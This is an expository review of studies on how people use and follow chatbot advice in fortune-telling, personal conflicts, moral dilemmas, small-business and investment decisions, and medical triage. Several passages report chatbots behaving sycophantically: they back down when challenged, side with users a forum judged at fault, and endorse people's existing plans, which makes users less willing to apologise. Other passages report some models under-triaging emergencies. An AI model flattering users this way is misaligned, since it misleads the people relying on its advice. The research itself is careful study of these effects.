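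Agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence of accuracy than users thought. One person who asked DeepSeek, Doubao and Gemini about career and money found their answers "roughly consistent on the big picture" and concluded that they must be accurate. But models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions with known outcomes. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models.

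Chatbots probably agree in part because they learned from much of the same text on the internet. If three chatbots learned from the same Bazi manuals, their answers aren't largely independent. They may also agree because they applied the same rules to the same birth date, as two sikidy diviners might when working from the same grid. That would show that they had followed the system correctly, but not that the system can predict anything.

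Another user pasted DeepSeek's reading into Gemini, which rejected all of it. When the user showed DeepSeek the rejection, DeepSeek conceded, and the user decided that Gemini knew slightly more. This test favours whichever model answers second, because some chatbots readily back down when challenged, as Cahyono and Subramanian found. Gemini might have conceded too if the user had given it a confident rebuttal from DeepSeek.

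All these users were at least trying to find out whether the readings were reliable. *Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It* (Ling, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that others reworded and repeated their questions until they got an answer they liked.

### Do the readings change what people do?

Lin and colleagues also interviewed 20 users, mostly students and young employees, and found that the readings rarely changed a decision. During the interview, each person asked a chatbot for a new reading and gave a rating from 0 to 100 before and after it. Seventeen rated their confidence about an outcome, such as whether a journal would accept their paper. Eleven of these ratings rose, five stayed the same and one fell, and the average change was 9.5 points. The largest change was in one woman's confidence in her earning potential, which rose from 60 to 90.

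The other three rated how likely they were to take a particular step, such as changing jobs. Their ratings moved by +5, +10 and −10, and none crossed 50. This is slight evidence, since there were only three people and no comparison group. Talking about a job change for an hour might shift someone's rating by ten points without any fortune-telling.

One interviewee recalled that she was strongly considering leaving her job when a chatbot advised her not to quit in 2025. The advice matched worries she already had, and she stayed. Another participant put off entering a competition, and a third suspended an investment. Lin and colleagues say the readings affected the timing of decisions, not their direction. That distinction seems too neat, because someone who would have resigned in March but is still in the job in December has spent most of a year differently. It is also unclear what the participants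 would have done without the readings, since the advice tended to agree with something they already felt.

Seventeen of the 20 participants noticed that the chatbot adapted its answers to their tone and expectations, for example by following every setback with a promise that things would improve. Two of them welcomed this because it gave them confidence, while two others wanted a neutral tone. People also turned vague warnings into sensible resolutions. One woman who was advised to look after her kidneys decided to stay up late less often. The reading may have helped her even though it wasn't based on any information about her kidneys.

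In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 30% of US adults said they consult astrology, tarot cards or a fortune-teller at least once a year, but few said they based major decisions on what they learned. *Can AI tell your future?*, an article from the religion news service RNS, cites the survey but also describes a woman in Greece who filed for divorce after a chatbot's reading of her coffee grounds suggested infidelity. People may understate a reading's influence, especially if they are embarrassed to admit that they followed it.

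### Tarot readers disagree about what to hand over

Tarot readers draw from a deck of 78 picture cards, usually at random, and interpret the cards in light of a question. Interpretation is much of the work. In an example from The Conversation's *How tarot readers are using AI*, someone thinking about a career change draws the Fool, which suggests a leap into the unknown, and the Ten of Wands, which suggests exhaustion. The cards could mean that the person should leave a tiring job, or that the next job will be just as tiring. A chatbot can choose between these meanings in seconds.

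For *Interpretive Cultures* (2026), Prock, Epstein and colleagues interviewed 12 North American card readers who used AI in their own practice. Three let the AI do all the interpreting and thought about the cards only afterwards. One of them said that combining several cards was like "doing sudoku" in her head, and another used AI when she was short of time. Other readers interpreted the cards first and then compared their interpretation with the chatbot's. A reader with 20 years' experience insisted on this order because an instant answer would deprive them of the moment of intuition. The more experienced readers generally worried that relying on AI would weaken their skill, though the study didn't test this.

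Some readers used the chatbot to question their first impression. One asked ChatGPT for three interpretations and considered which fit best. Another had noticed that ChatGPT could be "a little bit of a yes man" and asked it about blind spots. In Cheng and colleagues' terms, asking what the cards mean is oracle use, but asking for several interpretations is not. Having several interpretations doesn't remove confirmation bias, though, because the reader still chooses the one that feels right.

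Four of the 12 sometimes had AI draw the cards too. If a chatbot just names a card, unequal sampling probabilities may make some cards come up far more often than one time in 78. Some readers had ChatGPT run a random-number program instead, which avoids this problem. The reader with 20 years' experience said that a hallucination (a false statement that a model presents as fact) could be worth attention during a reading, like a card that falls out of the deck.

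These 12 people are probably more favourable to AI than most tarot readers. When the researchers asked forum moderators for permission to advertise the study, about three-quarters never replied, and 70% of the rest refused. More than half of those who refused mentioned AI.

### What human diviners object to

Some professional diviners object that chatbots make elementary mistakes. Jahin, a practitioner in Shenzhen, told RNS that he had asked one about a newborn baby, and it gave 2030 as an ideal year for the child to marry, at the age of five. He also argued that diviners often pass on their best knowledge in secret, so a model trained on public text can't have learned it. Two of the six diviners whom Li and colleagues interviewed said that a machine lacks the spiritual ability or "energy connection" a diviner needs, however much it has read. One of the two allowed that AI might replace beginners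 but not masters.

Anyone can confirm that a five-year-old is too young to marry. The argument from secret knowledge is partly plausible, since a model can't learn from texts it has never received, but outsiders can't judge whether the secret methods work any better. Spiritual ability is even harder to test, because a diviner can explain a wrong prediction by saying that the person who made it lacked the gift.

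Diviners also have a commercial reason to say these things. Some commented under posts about DeepSeek, advertising decades of experience for "only a few dozen yuan". Other commenters said that DeepSeek had given them nonsense and that they had then found a master whose predictions all came true. Li and colleagues read these comments as disguised advertising. Prompts were rarer among these advertisements than in any other category, and sharing a good prompt would give clients a reason not to pay a diviner.

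Money doesn't explain the whole objection. One ordinary user in the study, who had no services to sell, also said that divination depends on a human energy that AI can't perceive. And some professionals profit from the technology. RNS describes an astrologer to pop stars who runs her own customised chatbots, and a customer who learned only afterwards that the tarot reading she had bought online came from AI. Another online reader now films herself doing readings to prove they are her own. None of these sources compared how often the diviners' and the chatbots' predictions came true.

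## Do people follow AI advice in personal and strategic decisions, and are they better off?

Chat logs show what people ask a chatbot, but seldom what they do afterwards. To find out, researchers have assigned advice at random in experiments and recorded people's judgements, actions or earnings. People often follow the advice or shift towards it. There is much less evidence that it makes them better off, and in two studies of business decisions some participants did worse.

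Following advice counts as overreliance only if the advice was worse than the alternative, such as the person's own judgement or a friend's. If a woman follows a chatbot's suggestion to call her sister more often, judging whether she relied on it too much requires some idea of what she would otherwise have done and how that would have turned out.

### Two or three weeks after the conversation

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran a trial that followed people into their daily lives. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Each person chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, answered questions about it, and then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, one of the most widely used models at the time.

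The researchers randomly assigned people to nine versions of the conversation. In eight, the model gave advice on the chosen topic. These versions differed in how strongly the instructions stressed safety, whether the model was told to suggest concrete actions, and whether it was given the person's details and answers. In the ninth, a comparison group talked to the model about their hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and reported what they had done.

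Of those who had received personal advice, 75.6% said they had followed it. In the hobby group, 59.5% said they had followed suggestions from their chat. So much of the 75.6% seems to reflect how readily people act on any suggestion, or say they did. The gap of 16 percentage points is better evidence of what personal advice adds, but the personal conversations also contained more suggestions, so people had more chances to follow one. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may misremember what they did or give the answer they think researchers want.

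People were no less likely to follow advice when more was at stake. Luettgau and colleagues used a language model to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each recommended action was, and found that people followed even high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. People with moderately serious problems were the most likely to follow advice, but 62% of those with the most serious problems also followed it. The researchers see this as a possible sign that people misjudge when AI is competent. It could also be sensible, since high-stakes advice is sometimes right, as when a chatbot tells someone with chest pains to see a doctor.

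When the model had access to personal details, 77.7% of people followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. The researchers assigned access at random, so the details probably caused this small increase. Younger people, religious believers, experienced chatbot users and people who found the advice surprising were also more likely to follow it, but these are only correlations. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them.

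Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being by combining questionnaires on mood, health and satisfaction into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower, by 0.09, than people who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Between 6% and 8% of people in each condition moved into the range that suggests depression or anxiety, with no clear difference between conditions.

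People who followed the advice did feel better than people who ignored it. But this was just as true in the hobby group, where following the advice might have meant trying a new recipe. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely to act on a suggestion and to feel better a few weeks later, whatever the suggestion was.

The trial therefore gives no sign that advice on a personal problem improved well-being more than a chat about hobbies did. It had no group that talked to a friend or to nobody, so we can't compare the chatbot with those alternatives. It also provides little evidence about the worst cases, because a second model checked every message and blocked those it judged harmful. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

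### Was the advice worse than the alternative?

In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared language models' advice about well-being with top-voted advice on Reddit. Its two studies had 210 participants in total. The experts ranked the models' answers higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. They preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

For a person who would otherwise have asked a forum, following the chatbot doesn't look like overreliance by this standard. But the experts judged written answers, and nobody recorded what happened to people who acted on them. A longtime friend may also have information that neither a forum nor a chatbot has.

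Financial advice is easier to judge because economists have models of how much a person with a given income and age should save. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*, Taha Choukhmane, who teaches at the school, found that following AI advice would bring people's saving closer to the amounts in those models. But people who followed it would adjust their spending poorly after a change in income and draw down their savings too slowly in retirement.

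Stanford Graduate School of Business describes the same kind of test, with simulated savers who do what the AI recommends. Most of those over 30 built up meaningful savings, and many retired with more than $1 million. Of the real people who wrote the prompts, about 40% had less than $10,000. The comparison overstates the benefit of the advice, because simulated savers follow it for decades, while real people may agree with it and still not follow it. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that people who follow AI advice on saving generally rely on it too much.

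Most personal questions have no such benchmark. Akbulut and colleagues measured overreliance after five days of relationship advice, but they used a different task. Participants had to list unusual uses for a household item, the AI made some impossible suggestions, and the researchers counted how many of these suggestions the participants accepted. Researchers can't mark advice about a strained friendship as impossible in the same way.

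### Advice that takes the user's side

When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel, it usually gets only one person's account. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on three large sets of prompts and found that they endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. One set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these posters were, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average.

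The team then tested how such support affects people by asking 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. For half of them, the chatbot endorsed their behaviour about as often as commercial models do, and for the rest it disapproved. Afterwards, people with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves a little over 5 on a seven-point scale of being "in the right", compared with a little over 4 for the others. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

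In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply, either endorsing or critical. The effects were larger. Compared with critical replies, endorsing ones raised people's ratings of being in the right by 1.6 to 2.1 points and lowered their willingness to make amends by 1.0 to 1.3 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read an endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

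In one of these experiments, researchers told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed human more, but the reply shifted their judgements by about the same amount under either label. This suggests that they were responding to what the reply said, and a reply that said they were right was easy to accept. If they had been deferring to AI as an authority, the label should have changed the size of the shift. Their view of the source still mattered, because the effect was stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective.

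The size of these effects is harder to interpret, because every participant received either endorsement or disapproval. Endorsement may have made people more sure of themselves, disapproval may have made them less sure, or both may have contributed to the one-point gap. The team had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. The experiments also measured only what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

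In the imagined conflicts, Reddit users had agreed that the participant's character was at fault. By that standard, participants who became more certain they were right had moved further from the better answer. These experiments therefore come closer than any other research on personal advice to demonstrating overreliance. There was no such verdict for the 800 real conflicts, and some of those participants may not have needed to apologize.

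Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the endorsing chatbot for similar advice. But people want more than agreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the US and UK, then gave them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to take a promotion. For a person who puts family first, one adviser recommended staying in the current job for the sake of the children, another recommended staying to remain free for a bigger offer later, and the third recommended taking the promotion because the money would help the family.

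People chose the third kind of adviser 40% of the time and each of the other two about 30% of the time. The third kind shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, so they may have wanted an adviser who understood what they cared about and still told them something new. However, these were invented dilemmas, and people welcome a contrary view more easily about somebody else's promotion than about their own behaviour in a quarrel. People were also more cautious when the AI had a larger role. They declined all the advisers in 12% of choices when the task was to consult one, and in 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf.

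### Opposite advice on the same dilemma

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) tested what happens when a chatbot gives different people opposite advice. On 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, varying the wording and starting a new conversation each time. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. Either the wording or the random sampling could have caused the disagreement.

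A week later they showed 1,851 US residents one of these answers and one of two versions of the trolley problem. In both versions, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, a bystander can switch it to a track where it will kill one person. In the second, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people normally approve of switching the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

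People's judgements moved towards whichever answer they had read. In the bridge case this reversed the majority view, and most people who read an argument for the sacrifice approved of pushing the stranger. Attributing the answer to ChatGPT rather than to an unnamed moral adviser made little difference.

Participants also underestimated how much the advice influenced them. Most (80%) said they would have made the same judgement without it, but the judgements they claimed they would have made on their own still differed according to the advice they had been given. They tended to think other people were easier to sway, and only 67% thought the others would have made the same judgement without advice.

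As planned, Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people (41% of the sample) who could afterwards name both the adviser and the advice. People who remember advice have probably read it more carefully, so the effect on a typical reader may be smaller. The experiment had no group that judged without advice, and philosophers still disagree about the right answer, so it shows that the advice influenced people but can't show that they relied on it too much.

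*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) followed this up with two studies of 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice again had about as much influence as an expert's, and the influence extended beyond moral questions. But some decisions were resistant to it, particularly those that people base on negative emotions. The advice also had no effect when it recommended taking a small reward immediately.

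Later models have been more consistent on some dilemmas and less consistent on others. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked two OpenAI models from 2024 each version of the trolley problem 1,000 times, using identical wording each time. The newer model, o1-mini, writes out reasoning before it answers.

| Question | Model | Yes | No | Other reply | Refusal |
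|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever? | GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Pull the lever? | o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Push the stranger? | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Push the stranger? | o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

If two friends had each asked GPT-4o about the lever, there was about a 25% chance that one would get a yes and the other a no (2 × 0.415 × 0.307). With o1-mini, that chance was practically zero. For the stranger on the bridge, the chance was zero with GPT-4o and about 16% with o1-mini. For everyday conflicts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that only 35.7% of verdicts stayed the same across three ways of setting out the request.

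When a model's answers are split, its influence on different users partly cancels out, but a model that recommends pulling the lever 99% of the time pushes nearly everyone in the same direction. Pfeffer and colleagues point out that users may assume an update is an improvement and follow the new answers without noticing that the model's moral leaning has changed.

Participants give up nothing when they answer a trolley problem. In the more recent experiment, Maier and colleagues asked people to divide a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity, and promised to carry out the winner's decision. The AI adviser was ChatGPT-5.5, and the 572 participants included the human advisers. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to another participant and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the published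 margins of error leave a wide range for the AI's true effect compared with no advice, from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1.

This happened even though people rated the AI as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, and its advice as more convincing. Trust in an adviser is evidently a poor guide to whether the advice will change a decision. The amount people had in mind to give before the chat accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in what they gave.

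The content of the advice partly explains the result. When the advisers named a figure, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90, so there was little reason for the two groups to differ. When asked directly how it would divide the money, the same model gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it moved towards what each person already wanted and endorsed their plan in 87% of the chats, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Krügel and colleagues had assigned different people to opposing arguments, which could change more minds.

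Advice with a clear direction can influence people even when real money is at stake. In an experiment by Leib and colleagues, cited by Maier and colleagues, advice to be dishonest made people less honest, whether a human or an AI had written it. But in a study by Landes and colleagues, described by Akbulut and colleagues, few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

### Small businesses in Kenya

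Business decisions often have no obvious right answer, but researchers can measure revenue and profit. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya and gave a randomly chosen half an AI adviser. The adviser ran on GPT-4 and replied through WhatsApp, the country's main messaging service, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. The owners worked in trades such as food, farming and car washing, and 80% had never used ChatGPT or anything like it. The trial ran from May to November 2023.

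The final version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found no clear effect on average revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start did nearly 10% worse with the AI adviser than similar owners without it, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained more than 15%. If the two groups were equally large, the average effect would be a gain of about 2.5%, which is hard to detect given the ordinary fluctuations of 640 small firms.

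The owners in both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but the two groups put different suggestions into practice. Suppose the chatbot tells two car-wash owners to cut prices, advertise and offer a discount to regular customers. An owner who knows that most of her customers come from the taxi rank next door may ignore the first two suggestions and try the third. An owner who cuts prices without knowing whether more cars will come may earn less from the same number of cars.

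This is evidence that the struggling owners relied too much on the advice, and it is stronger than anything in the research on personal advice. Similar owners in the comparison group used their own judgement and did better on average. The result comes from dividing the sample, so it is less certain than a result for the whole group. The difference between the two kinds of owner, more than a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much businesses normally vary), is more certain than either figure alone. Newer models might make fewer bad suggestions than GPT-4 did, but an owner would still have to choose among their suggestions.

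Otis and colleagues' result also complicates the idea that people should simply defer less. The successful owners followed some of the advice too, and may have profited from it. They seem to have had better grounds for deciding which parts to ignore.

### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

Experienced managers can misjudge AI advice too. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers and executives a chart of chip-maker Nvidia's recent share prices. Each first privately forecast the price a month later. Half then put questions to ChatGPT while the others discussed the share with their peers, and everyone forecast again (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*).

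The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to their peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. The ChatGPT users would have done better to keep their first forecast or to ask a colleague, so they meet the definition of overreliance on both counts.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues think ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers probably gave the executives a strong sense of assurance, but the experiment didn't isolate this cause. A group of peers differs from a chatbot in many ways. For example, one of the peers may say the price has already risen too far. A manager alone with a chatbot hears an objection only if the chatbot raises one or the manager asks for one.

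The loss of accuracy is also less certain than the shift in mood. All the forecasts were about one share, so they were mostly right or wrong together. If Nvidia had jumped unexpectedly the following month, the optimists would have looked right. The increase in confidence doesn't depend on how the price moved, and it would matter in a company where the most confident person tends to win the argument.

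### Politicians and a general

Astrologers advised rulers in medieval Europe, as Cheng and colleagues note in their study of oracle use. Some leaders today have said publicly that they consult chatbots, but little is known about what difference it makes.

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He said he asked what others had done and whether his government should think the complete opposite. He was asking for information and other points of view, which does not appear to be oracle use. Critics still objected that voters had not elected ChatGPT, and his spokesman replied that Kristersson did not give the chatbots sensitive information.

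Two months later Major General William Taylor, who commanded the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he and "Chat" had become "really close". *Business Insider* reported that he was using it to help him make better decisions as a commander, but he did not name a decision it had changed.

In March 2025, *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. He had asked why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI, and which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience. The second was a request for a recommendation, though not on a matter of state. The history doesn't show whether either answer influenced policy, and his department said that ChatGPT did not replace the advice he received from officials.

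## Do people rely too much on chatbots for medical decisions?

It is easier to check whether someone was wrong to follow a chatbot on a medical question than on one about a career or a friendship, because doctors can often agree on what a patient should do. In experiments, members of the public have trusted poor answers, and doctors have given up correct answers because an AI tool disagreed. But both groups have also ignored correct advice, and some of these people would have done better to rely on the AI more.

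### How many people ask, and how many skip the doctor

KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had asked an AI tool about their physical or mental health in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026, in which 34% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for health. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

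In KFF's poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. So roughly 12% of all adults asked AI about a physical problem and did not follow up. Among adults under 30, the share was 21%. Of the people who had asked about their mental health, 42% said they followed up.

These people did not necessarily rely on the chatbot too much. Someone who asks about a cold, reads that it should pass and stays at home has probably made a sensible choice. The poll doesn't show what the chatbots advised, whether the advice was right or whether people acted on it. Of the users, 65% said they asked AI at least partly because they thought its information was as reliable as a provider's, but only 18% called this a major reason.

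### Why good models did not lead to good decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 people in the UK that tested whether chatbots help people make medical decisions. Each participant read a description of a patient and imagined being that person. They then chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three groups used chatbots running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

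When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. In each group of people using the same models, fewer than 34.5% of answers named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action.

The participants without a chatbot, who used their usual sources, made the right decision about where to seek care about as often as those with one, but they were better at identifying the problem. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which is like the difference between 33% and 46%.

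Participants were partly responsible for the trouble because they left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of its replies to the full descriptions, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants.

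People also failed to use correct suggestions. In roughly half of the conversations in which a chatbot named a relevant condition, the participant's final answer didn't include one. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Simple deference can't explain why many participants received a correct answer and didn't adopt it.

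In two conversations with GPT-4o, the participants had the same case, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is a dangerous bleed around the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a warning sign of this kind of bleed. That detail may have changed the advice, but chatbots sample their replies, so one pair of conversations can't show how much of the difference was due to it.

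A doctor would probably have asked how the headache began. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors reached the final diagnosis in 66 cases from the referral letter and the patient's account alone. Much of a doctor's skill lies in asking questions, because patients don't know which details matter.

Participants do not seem to have noticed how little the chatbots helped them. Those who used GPT-4o were more likely than those who used no chatbot to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

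### Can people tell a poor answer from a good one?

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, a much older model than today's chatbots, answer 150 questions that patients had put to doctors on a health website. Four doctors rated the answers, and the researchers classed 44% as low in accuracy. The researchers then showed members of the public a mixture of answers without saying who wrote them.

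| Answer | Readers who judged it valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers rated GPT-3's low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. The small differences in GPT-3's favour could be due to chance. Readers also found both kinds of GPT-3 answer easier to understand, and a clear answer may seem more trustworthy than a hurried one from a busy doctor.

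The title's claim that people "over trust" AI needs some qualification. An answer counted as low in accuracy even if three of the four doctors had marked it "maybe" and the fourth "yes", so some of these answers may have been mostly right. The doctors' attitudes to AI may also have affected their ratings. Doctors who knew which answers came from AI rated them as less accurate than the human ones, while six other doctors who did not know saw no significant difference. The readers were also imagining themselves as patients, so they had no symptoms of their own to compare with the advice.

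Readers didn't know the source of the answers, so they weren't deferring to AI as such either. In another experiment, the researchers labelled the answers with a source. The labels had little effect overall, but people trusted the accurate GPT-3 answers more when they thought a doctor had written them.

A small comparison of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude suggests that the problem persists. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between the three chatbots' answers, but ten members of the public rated all three favourably and about the same.

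### Should I go to hospital?

A worried person's most important question is often how soon to get help. Sorting patients by urgency is called triage. Advice that is less urgent than it should be is under-triage, and advice that is more urgent is over-triage.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. That month Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 60 written cases. They made 16 versions of each case by varying details such as the patient's race and sex, and required the chatbot to choose one of four levels of urgency. According to their log, the model was a version of GPT-5-mini that reasons before it answers. It underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies, usually by recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency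 department. It also overestimated the urgency of 65% of the cases that patients could safely watch at home.

The first figure covers only worsening asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). The chatbot recommended care that wasn't urgent enough for 28 of the 32 asthma messages and 5 of the 32 ketoacidosis messages. It recommended emergency care for all 128 messages in a separate set about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta.

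In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same cases to six newer models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original instructions, the models under-triaged the asthma and ketoacidosis cases 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the messages as a patient might write them and let the models reply freely, the rate rose to 50%. It fell to 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten messages with a single letter.

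The 50% looks worse than it is. Every free reply that counted as under-triage was graded as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the replies typically told the patient to be seen the same day. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, they also said to check glucose and ketones at once and go to the emergency department if the levels were high. The original researchers considered the asthma case clearly an emergency, but the doctor who reviewed a sample of replies disagreed. So the 52% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots send people with emergencies to the wrong place. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and their results don't show that it is safe.

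According to Advisory Board (2026), a healthcare research company, OpenAI responded that the test did not reflect typical use, because people can ask follow-up questions and give more context. That criticism is fair, since the test banned clarifying questions. But participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment could say as much as they liked, and many still left out important symptoms.

Other people's opinions also affected the chatbot's advice. In borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were both acceptable, adding a line that said family or friends had played down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%, mostly towards less urgent care. If a patient mentions that her husband thinks it is nothing, the chatbot may therefore recommend less urgent care, and she may take that as an independent second opinion.

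### Asking the same medical question again

The 16 versions of each case differed in their details, so they don't show how often a chatbot changes its answer to an identical question. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) measured this in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, using 45 real cases from an online forum. They gave each case ten times to 22 OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.2, and had them choose between emergency care, a non-urgent visit to a doctor and self-care.

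The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when answers agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.65 for GPT-5 with reasoning to 0.97 for GPT-4.5. GPT-5.2 scored 0.85 with reasoning and 0.93 without. For 20 of the 45 cases, o4-mini on its high reasoning setting gave the right advice in some trials and the wrong advice in others.

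Consistent advice could still be wrong. GPT-5.2 with reasoning was wrong in 217 of its 450 answers, and in all but one of these it recommended more urgent care than the patient needed. The older o1-mini was the most accurate model, at 74%. Because most errors overstated the urgency, taking the least urgent of the ten answers to each case raised accuracy by four percentage points on average. But this rule is dangerous for patients. Only two of the cases were emergencies, and GPT-5 sometimes missed one of them, so a patient with that emergency who took the mildest of its ten answers would have stayed away from the emergency department.

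A test from July 2026 included many more emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, then repeated all the questions about ten days later. Fifty of the questions described situations that needed emergency care.

| Chatbot | Clinically consistent in both rounds | Emergencies under-triaged in the first round |
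|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 84.7% | 22% |

The clinical content of ChatGPT-5.5's answers changed between the two rounds for nine of 150 questions. Sampling may not be the only reason, because the companies could have altered their systems in between. It is more worrying that the chatbot missed four of the 50 emergencies (8%). The researchers deliberately included many dangerous situations, so these rates don't apply to everyday questions.

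Doctors disagree about urgency too. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 50 clinicians rated the urgency of written psychiatric cases on a four-level scale, and two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable with how often a chatbot agrees with itself, because it measures agreement between different people. Still, a patient who got different advice from two chatbots might also have got different advice from two doctors.

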